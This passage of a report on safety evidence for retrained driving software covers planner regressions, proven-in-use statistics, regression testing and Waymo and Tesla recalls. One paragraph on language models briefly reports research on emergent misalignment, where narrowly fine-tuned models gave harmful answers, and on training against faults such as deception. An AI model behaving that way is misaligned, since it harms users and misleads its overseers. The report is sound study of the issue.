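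The labels could also cause losses directly. In an earlier test on different recordings, the large detector's average precision for people was 45%, compared with 17% for the small one. The large detector still makes many mistakes, and the system treats its output as the truth. If the large detector misses a pedestrian that the small one had found, the retraining teaches the small detector to miss that pedestrian too.

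### Two driving planners, seven updates each

The most detailed evidence on pass-to-fail cases in driving comes from *Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which presents the benchmark ContinualDrive. The researchers repeatedly updated two learned planners, PlanTF (about 2 million parameters) and Diffusion Planner (about 6 million). Both calculate a path for the car from the positions of other road users, a map and a route. The data came from nuPlan, a public collection of real driving logs with a simulator.

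Li and colleagues divided 413,939 training samples into seven groups by type of situation, such as following another car, waiting for a pedestrian or standing in traffic. They trained each planner on one group after another and compared the results with the deployed version, meaning the planner before any of these updates. They tried four methods:

- **Full fine-tuning** can change every weight.
- **Adapters** are small trainable blocks that developers insert into a network while its original weights stay frozen. They amounted to 1.62% of PlanTF's parameters and 0.61% of Diffusion Planner's.
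- **Adapters with replay** also train on 512 stored samples from each group that the planner has already learned.
- **Adapters with gradient projection** remove from each training step the part that would most affect earlier groups. The last row of the brake rule table does this perfectly for C. In the real planners, some of the effect leaked through.

Each method ran three times on each planner, once as the main run, once with a different random seed and once with the groups in reverse order, for a total of 24 core runs. The closed-loop test had 56 target scenarios, eight 20-second scenarios from each group. A planner passed a scenario if the car caused no collision, stayed on the drivable area, drove in the right direction and made a minimum amount of progress.

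The deployed PlanTF passed 32 of the 56 scenarios and the deployed Diffusion Planner passed 48. The table shows how many of these passes each planner had lost after all seven updates in the main run, and how many earlier failures had become passes:

| Method | PlanTF: lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
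| Adapters with replay | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 |

Diffusion Planner failed twice as many previously passed tests after retraining with the adapters as after full fine-tuning, even though all its original weights were frozen during adapter training. Replay almost eliminated these failures, but it helped PlanTF much less.

No core run measurably improved on the deployed version in closed loop. Li and colleagues calculated 96 confidence intervals for the final versions, using two scores and two kinds of simulated traffic, and none lay entirely above zero. This test could have missed a small improvement, because 56 scenarios are enough to reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17 or more in a driving score that runs from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues therefore tested the eight final versions from the main runs on 630 target scenarios, and all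 eight scored below the deployed version. For Diffusion Planner, the gap was small with replay, which scored 0.820 against the deployed version's 0.851, and smaller with gradient projection, which scored 0.829.

Training on one group at a time explains much of the loss. When Li and colleagues trained on all seven groups together, PlanTF's driving score with full fine-tuning was 0.480 instead of 0.258, and Diffusion Planner's with adapters was 0.822 instead of 0.318. Joint training still did not improve on the deployed versions, which had scored 0.528 and 0.823.

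### Which scenarios changed

Retraining on one group of scenarios also changed many results in the other groups. In PlanTF's main runs, an average update reversed the pass/fail result in 26 to 29% of the scenarios from the *other* six groups, or about 13 of 48. Gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the pass rate for these scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. With full fine-tuning, each of the 32 scenarios that the deployed PlanTF passed was failed by at least one of its seven successors.

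Some of this variation comes from randomness in training. For PlanTF, two runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios, depending on the method. The simulator did not cause these differences, since 2,048 repeat tests of the deployed versions gave identical results. Engineers who want to know whether a particular dataset is harmful need to subtract the effect of the seed. The cause doesn't matter for a safety case, because either way the car fails a scenario that it used to pass.

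The content of the new data did not reliably predict what would change. PlanTF had already trained on the main run's first group before deployment, but updating it on that group still accounted for between 44% and 93%, depending on the method, of the drop in driving score that Li and colleagues found when they tested each group immediately after its training. The highest figure, for full fine-tuning, may partly reflect a technical problem with how the network normalises its data.

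Training on the last group, standing in traffic, had opposite effects on the two planners. After PlanTF's adapters were trained on it, the planner passed 13 more of the 48 scenarios from other groups and failed none that it had passed before. After Diffusion Planner's adapters were trained on the same group, its driving score collapsed. An impact analysis based only on the new data could not have predicted both results.

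Open-loop tests would have missed many of the losses. In 6 of PlanTF's 12 runs, the final version stayed closer to the recorded human drivers' paths than the deployed version did, but all 12 drove worse in closed loop. The six that stayed closer each failed 7 to 12 of the 32 scenarios that the deployed version had passed.

### The order of the updates

Training on the standing-in-traffic group caused damage wherever the group came in the training order. With adapters alone, it raised Diffusion Planner's average position error on the other six groups by 8.2 metres when the group came last, 9.3 metres when it came first and 9.9 metres when it came fourth. The order determined whether a later update could repair the damage. With the groups in reverse order, Diffusion Planner's adapters finished with 4 lost passes, compared with 28 in the main run.

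How much replay helped depended heavily on the order of the groups. In the main run, Diffusion Planner's final driving score was 0.828 with replay and 0.318 without it. In reverse order, the scores were 0.786 and 0.776. Replay could not prevent the damage when the harmful group came first, because there were no samples from earlier groups to replay and Li and colleagues had stored none of the data used to train the deployed version.

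Each release needs its own comparison with the version in service, because an intermediate update can perform much worse than the final one. The reversed sequence ended with only a mild decline, but if a manufacturer had released every update, its cars would have driven for a while with a planner whose average position error was 11.1 metres, compared with 3.0 metres for the deployed version.

The order also affected which method performed best, far more than the random seed did. Li and colleagues checked 83 claims that one method beats another on a given measure, and only nine remained true when they changed both the seed and the order. A manufacturer should be wary of choosing a retraining method because it did well in one sequence of updates.

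### How far to trust the experiment

ContinualDrive simulates a stream of updates by rearranging existing logs. The data did not come from a fleet in service or arrive in chronological order. More importantly, each update trained the planner on another batch of ordinary driving. A manufacturer retrains a planner to repair a weakness it has found and collected examples of, which leaves more room for improvement.

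The group names are also misleading. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples show the situation in the name. The training samples for the pick-up and drop-off group showed only car parks, while its test scenes were mostly real pick-up and drop-off areas. A poor result on that group may simply mean that the planner could not transfer what it learned from car parks to those areas.

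Li and colleagues trained the deployed version of PlanTF themselves, and it failed 24 of the 56 scenarios before any update. Nobody would release a planner that failed so often. Diffusion Planner started from its official weights, which are averaged over many training steps, but the updates did not use this averaging. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to its collapse. They also kept the last version from each training run instead of choosing the best one, whereas a manufacturer would discard a version that drove so badly.

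The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often retraining makes a commercial planner worse, but a few clear examples are enough to show that retraining can cause widespread failures while most of the weights stay frozen. In extra runs, Li and colleagues used LoRA, another common way of training few parameters. Diffusion Planner again got much worse in the main order, but in the other two orders both planners finished within 0.03 of the deployed version's driving score, and a few runs finished slightly above it.

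### Narrow training in language models

Narrow training can affect language models much more broadly or much more narrowly than developers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the opposite problem at the AI company Anthropic, where alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and efforts to shape the character of its Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. Results can also fall in between. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to devise training against ten faults, including deception. The best methods also reduced the faults in tests that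 the agents had not trained for, and largely preserved the models' other abilities. Planners and detectors are very different from language models, so these results are little guide to how often such effects occur in cars. But they give engineers another reason not to infer how far a retraining's effects will spread from the subject of its data.

### What the size of a weight change can tell engineers

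The size of a change does limit its effect. In the brake rule, a score can change by at most the distance the weights move multiplied by the length of the input. The input in case C has a length of 0.76 and a score of 0.12, so any update that moves the weights by less than 0.15 is certain to keep that score positive. Certified update regions apply similar reasoning to whole networks, but the weight changes they can certify for deep networks are very small.

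Outside such a proven limit, the size of an update is a poor measure of its impact. In the brake rule, a move of 0.22 broke C, while moves of 0.11, 1.26 and 2.28 did not. A planner's "0.61% of parameters" is an even weaker measure, because it gives the share of parameters the developers allowed to change, not how far those parameters moved. For PlanTF, the adapters caused fewer losses than full fine-tuning in the main run (12 against 19), but each method caused 17 with the second seed. Engineers may reasonably try a small update first, but its size does not justify less testing.

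Training only an adapter while the other layers stay frozen can also change the output for any scene, because the frozen layers after the adapter receive different inputs. Engineers can rely on old test results only for outputs that don't depend on any changed weight, such as those of a separate traffic-sign branch.

Replay is more useful, because it trains the new version on old cases directly. It also needed little extra data in ContinualDrive, at most 3,072 stored samples and 19% more training examples per run. But it protects only behaviour that the stored samples represent. Li and colleagues left an eighth group, high-speed driving, out of all the updates to see how it would be affected. With replay, Diffusion Planner still passed all eight high-speed scenarios, but its average position error on high-speed samples rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. PlanTF passed six of the eight scenarios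 before the updates. With replay, it passed seven after the main run but only two when the groups were in reverse order. Eight scenarios are too few for firm conclusions, but the losses are consistent with this limit of replay.

A manufacturer can improve on this by keeping samples of the deployed version's training data and replaying them from the first update onwards. The developers in the earlier pedestrian detector example went further and retrained on the whole of the old training set plus the 20,000 night images. This should protect daytime detection better than training on the night images alone. But the high negative flip rate in *Backward Compatibility* came from training on old and new data together, so the engineers still need to repeat the daytime tests and examine the pass-to-fail cases.

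## What tests and past road miles prove about a new version

A manufacturer that updates its cars every six weeks knows far more about old versions than about the one it is about to release. ISO 26262 has a rule for counting a part's past record in its favour, but ISO wrote it for parts that stay the same. A retrained pedestrian detector is a changed part, even if its predecessor worked for years without an incident.

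### Credit for trouble-free service

Clause 14 of Part 8 lets a manufacturer use the service record of an element, such as a part that already runs in another car model, in place of some of the usual development evidence. This is called a proven-in-use argument. The element's incident rate must be below a limit that depends on the ASIL, which for ASIL D is one incident per billion hours, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018).

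The number of hours needed follows from a short calculation. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be confident at level c that the true rate is below λ, engineers need this chance to be no more than 1 − c, which gives

t = −ln(1 − c) / λ

ISO 26262 requires 70% confidence, so the incident-free hours needed are 1.2 divided by the target incident rate. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* applies the standard's formula, which also covers records with incidents, to a rate of 10^-7 per hour and gets 12 million hours. The ASIL D target is a hundred times stricter, so it requires 1.2 billion hours. A single incident in that time would raise the requirement to about 2.4 billion.

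Suppose a robotaxi company has 2,000 cars that each drive 15 hours a day. In the six weeks between updates, they drive 2,000 × 15 × 42 = 1.26 million hours.

| Rate to be shown | Hours without incident, 70% confidence | Hours without incident, 95% confidence | Time the fleet needs at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 per hour | 12 million | 30 million | 1.1 years |
| 10^-8 per hour | 120 million | 300 million | 11 years |
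| 10^-9 per hour | 1.2 billion | 3 billion | 110 years |

If every update resets the count, the fleet never gets beyond 1.26 million hours, which is enough to show a rate of about one incident per million hours. A million private cars each driven an hour a day would reach 1.2 billion hours in a little over three years, but only if nobody changed the software in the meantime.

On a strict reading, every update resets the count of hours. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) takes the rule to require exactly the same software binary and the same processor chip, and new weights change the binary. ISO leaves some room for changes, since the worked example in its guidelines for the first edition (ISO, 2012) includes a change analysis. Engineers who add the missing bounds check to the braking ECU could show that the repaired function treats every valid wheel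 number as before, and then argue that the old hours still count, but they cannot make that argument for a retrained detector.

*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a rail standard's recommendations for its two highest safety levels: a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience and detailed records of even minor changes. The robotaxi fleet would reach a million hours between updates, but no version would stay in service for two years.

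Even when the software hasn't changed, operating hours are a rough measure of experience. Analog Devices points out that software failures depend more on the inputs the software receives than on elapsed time, and that some failures are never reported. Two thousand cars may log a million hours in the same dry summer without ever driving on an icy road.

### What the old miles are still worth

Throwing away the whole record also seems wrong. If the old version drove for years without an incident and the new one is closely related, most people would trust the new one more than a system with no history. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the usual choice between reusing old evidence in full and discarding it. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others have developed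 over many years.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a complete prior distribution, which says how likely every possible failure rate is before any testing. Nobody can defend such a distribution in detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) describes a conservative version in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is below some value. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit this belief.

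Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a car fails in no more than 1 scenario in 10,000, and wants to show that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 80% exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000. After n scenarios without a failure, the confidence is

0.8 × 0.9999^n / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

This comes to 91% after 1,000 scenarios and 98% after 3,000. The classical formula would require almost 2,400 scenarios to reach 91%, so the prior belief of 80% replaces more than half of the testing. The assessor needs some basis for that belief.

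Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use evidence from before a change by adding a second belief, that the new situation is no worse than the old one. In their example, the same car moves from winter to summer driving, and they are 90% sure that summer is no worse, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count as much as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt that summer is no worse.

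That paper leaves software updates to future work, although earlier studies applied similar mathematics to improved versions of a vehicle. The main obstacle is justifying the belief that goes into the mathematics. Weather records can support the belief about summer, but it is hard to say what evidence would support a figure of 90% for a retrained planner, especially since the planners in ContinualDrive got worse with retraining.

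A small doubt about the new version also matters a great deal when failure rates are low. If engineers are 99% sure that it is as safe as the old one, but allow a 1% chance that it is 100 times worse, the expected incident rate is about twice the old one. More hours driven by the old version cannot change that ratio. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, the work for Britain's defence laboratory, goes further and says that using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for learned components, because nobody can explain the models well enough. That seems too strong if the new version has passed a good comparison with the old one, but the safety argument then depends mostly on that comparison.

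The old records must also show the type of each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs without this information can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For a safety monitor, such logs would count a needless intervention and a missed danger as one failure each. A detector with two false alarms and two missed pedestrians would therefore have the same total as one with four missed pedestrians.

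### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has by far the largest public record of driverless driving in the United States. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, as one running total, broken down by city. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) uses the first 56.7 million of these miles to compare Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers, separately for 11 types of crash.

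Pooling miles this way is reasonable for judging how safe the service has been so far, but it gives much weaker evidence about the newest version. Suppose earlier versions drove 200 million miles with one crash per million miles, and a new version then drives 10 million miles with two per million. The pooled rate rises only from 1.00 to 1.05. Outsiders also cannot easily separate the versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an insurance study, divided 648 reported crashes among three software versions but had to estimate the mileage by interpolating between totals Waymo had announced.

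Waymo does not approve releases on pooled miles alone. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the company's 12 criteria for a new release. Three of them show how it uses tests and old data:

- **Collision avoidance.** The new version drives through simulated conflicts that other road users cause, and Waymo compares the outcomes with those of a reference model, such as one of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. Each group of scenarios has its own pass mark.
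- **Predicted collisions.** Analysts estimate a collision rate per million miles from real and simulated events, including some from past operations. They compare it with a human benchmark and look for regressions against earlier releases.
- **Traffic rules.** The new version has to reach minimum scores in set groups of scenarios, and for the most important rules Waymo also estimates how often it would break them on the road.

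Data from earlier versions count only if those versions "remain behaviorally relevant", and Favarò and colleagues say that how much to rely on the data depends partly on how much has changed. This is a sensible compromise between keeping and discarding the old miles, but they give no rule for deciding what is still relevant and do not publish the pass marks. Scoring by group also allows a new version to do worse in some scenarios if it does better in others.

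### Building a regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that engineers repeat on every new version. For a driving component, most of these tests should be closed-loop, and the old and new versions should drive the same scenarios so that engineers can examine each one that the old version passed and the new version failed. Both runs of a scenario should start from the same positions and use the same random numbers for the simulated traffic, although the scenes will still diverge once the two versions act differently.

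One run per scenario is not enough if results vary from run to run. If engineers run two identical copies of a planner once on each of 1,000 scenarios, and each run has a 90% chance of passing, they will find about 90 apparent losses and 90 apparent gains. A single run of each version can also miss a real loss. If the old version passes a scenario 90% of the time and the new one only 60%, one run of each has a 36% chance of showing the loss and a 6% chance of showing a gain. Repeated runs let engineers compare pass rates. A scenario that the car passes 90% of the time still needs attention, because the car would fail it about one time in ten on the road.

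Developers should rerun the cases that prompted the fix, since an update that still fails them has not worked. Passing them is weak evidence that the fix works, for two reasons. First, developers chose these cases because the old version had failed them. If the old version fails a certain kind of scenario at random 20% of the time, about 80% of the recorded failures will pass on a second run without any fix. Second, if the recorded cases were in the new training set, the model may have learned those particular scenes and little else.

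The suite therefore needs held-out cases, which are of the same kind but were not used in the fix. The formula for service hours also works for counting scenes. If a detector handles 300 randomly chosen new scenes without a miss, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such scenes. If it handles only 20 without a miss, they can claim only that it misses fewer than about 14%. Developers should hold out whole events, and preferably whole places, because two frames taken a second apart on the same street are nearly identical.

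### When the test software changes too

Engineers can also mistake a change in the test software for a change in the model. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop. In each of 506 tests, the model is given two videos, one physically possible and one impossible (a solid object passing through a barrier, for example), and has to pick the possible one. Huo and colleagues ran every test with four settings for how much of the video the model is given. For each test, they recorded how many of the four settings led to a correct answer.

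They then kept the weights of Meta's model V-JEPA 2 fixed and changed only the software that runs and scores the tests.

| Change to the test software | Accuracy | Tests with a different result | Worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of an averaging fault | 48.3% to 48.5% | 11 | 5 / 6 |
| Different handling of the earlier frames | 48.5% to 51.1% | 214 | 114 / 100 |

After the second change, the number of tests with a correct majority verdict fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy rose because more tests ended in a two-two tie and ties do not count towards accuracy. A pass-to-fail check based only on majority verdicts would have missed 43 of the 114 tests that got worse, because in those 43 the model gave fewer correct answers but the majority verdict stayed the same.

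V-JEPA 2 was right about half the time, no better than guessing, so its answers may have been unusually easy to change. Huo and colleagues also defined their comparison after seeing both changes, and they did not test a retraining. Their practical advice is still sound: engineers should record the version of the test software along with the model, and run the old and new models on the same version. If a manufacturer upgrades its simulator between releases, the old model's stored results are no longer a fair baseline, and the manufacturer has to run the old model through the scenarios again.

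### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights with its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too soon. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking a school bus. Older features, which keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, then moved it out of the way. These features had not caused this behaviour before. An impact analysis limited to the quality of the predictions could easily have missed the effect on the older features.

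1. In mid-September, Waymo deployed the release widely.
2. On 22 September, a car passed a school bus in what Waymo later identified as the first known case.
3. In October, engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events.
4. On 30 October, a safety committee approved an unscheduled fix.
5. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed it in stages on all affected cars.
6. On 10 December, it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

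Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The report does not say whether the prediction method was a learned model or whether the change was a retraining. Waymo had published its 12 release criteria in May, so it presumably applied them to the August release.

The fix did not stop the illegal passes. The Austin school district counted 19, including five after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. On 24 November, the regulator asked Waymo whether it had developed a suitable fix and whether it would stop driving at school pick-up times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

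At least one later case had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigators, says five other vehicles also passed the bus. The wrong answer was a human error, but the report does not explain why the software needed human input. A simulation of the driving software alone would not have included the worker's mistake.

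In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, saying that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the company reported the fix complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), and the inquiry is not a finding of fault. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if it had made them less frequent. To judge whether the fix worked, the regulator needs to know how many school buses the cars encountered in each period and what caused each later incident.

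### Tesla's withdrawn beta and later recalls

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta to a limited group of customers. The next morning, drivers began to report false collision warnings and sudden braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warning and automatic braking, restored earlier software, or did both. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with NHTSA, lists 11,728 cars, 39 customer reports and no known crashes.

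An ordinary software fault caused the neural networks to produce wrong outputs. When a car woke from a standby mode, communication between two chips could break down. The video networks on one chip then ran irregularly and output negative speeds for other vehicles. Rerunning the networks on stored images would probably not have revealed the fault, since nothing in the report suggests that the weights were wrong. Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault at will by that evening, and they sent out a repair on Monday after failing to trigger it in the new version. That test was fairly strong evidence because the engineers knew the cause and could recreate the conditions for it. Developers who retrain a detector usually know only which pictures it got wrong, so passing those pictures is weaker evidence that the problem is fixed.

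Other recalls show how often the public record leaves the role of learning open.

| Recall or incident | What went wrong | Was a learned part at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | New predictions triggered an older feature | Not stated |
| Waymo, Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gave a wrong answer | Human error, though the car's reason for asking is unknown |
| Tesla, false braking, 2021 | Two chips lost communication | No, the fault was in ordinary software |
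| Tesla, rolling stops, 2022 | Cars rolled through stop signs as designed | No, Tesla had introduced the function deliberately |
| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | Cars slowed but did not always stop | Not stated |
| Waymo, motorway roadworks, 2026 | Cars could enter closed construction zones | Not stated |

Tesla released the rolling-stop function in October 2020 and agreed to disable it in January 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). Comparing versions would not have identified it as a fault, because the software did what its developers wanted.

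The flooded-road case most clearly shows the limits of relying on accumulated miles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo software from March 2022 to April 2026. Waymo decided on the recall after an empty car drove into deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. In four years of driving, this weakness had not led to a recall, presumably because the cars seldom encountered fast roads that were flooded.

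### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In shadow running, the new version calculates its outputs from live sensor data while the old version drives. This works well for perception and prediction. Engineers can compare the path the new version predicted for another car with the path that car took, which the prediction cannot have influenced. Shadow running works less well for a planner. If the new planner would have braked and the old one did not, engineers have to simulate what would have happened next, because it isn't in the recording. The problem Salako and Muhammad found with logs that omit the type of failure is easier to avoid in shadow running, because the car can store both versions' outputs.

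A staged release tests the new version while it controls the car, but on only a few cars at first. Favarò and colleagues list gradual rollout, limits on total mileage and limits for each city among the ways Waymo controls the risk of a new version. If a company starts with 100 of its 2,000 cars for a week, it might get 10,500 hours of driving. A fault that causes an incident once in 20,000 hours has a 41% chance of appearing in that week. In the full fleet, it would cause more than one incident a day. Staging is good at catching common faults while few people are exposed, but it gives almost no information about a rate near 10^-9 per hour. Waymo's school-bus release was dated almost four weeks before its wide deployment, and the first known incident came after that deployment.

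Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini turned staging into a formal argument, which Salako and Muhammad summarise. Safe driving in one stage supports a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead, and more evidence justifies more driving. This requires far less evidence than a claim about the car's whole life. But each new version needs its own starting belief, and frequent updates leave little time for confidence to grow. Public authorities are not yet equipped to follow this evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on an EU-funded project, describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as still conceptual.

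Rollback adds no evidence about the new version, but it limits how long a mistake lasts. The evidence for the old version is still valid if the rest of the car has not changed. Tesla rolled back within a day. Waymo's recall report describes only a new fix for the school-bus behaviour, with no mention of whether the company considered returning to the software from before August. Rollback would not have helped with flooded roads, because that recall covered every version since March 2022. Waymo instead kept its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In June 2026 it also restricted motorway driving while it worked on the roadworks fault, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).
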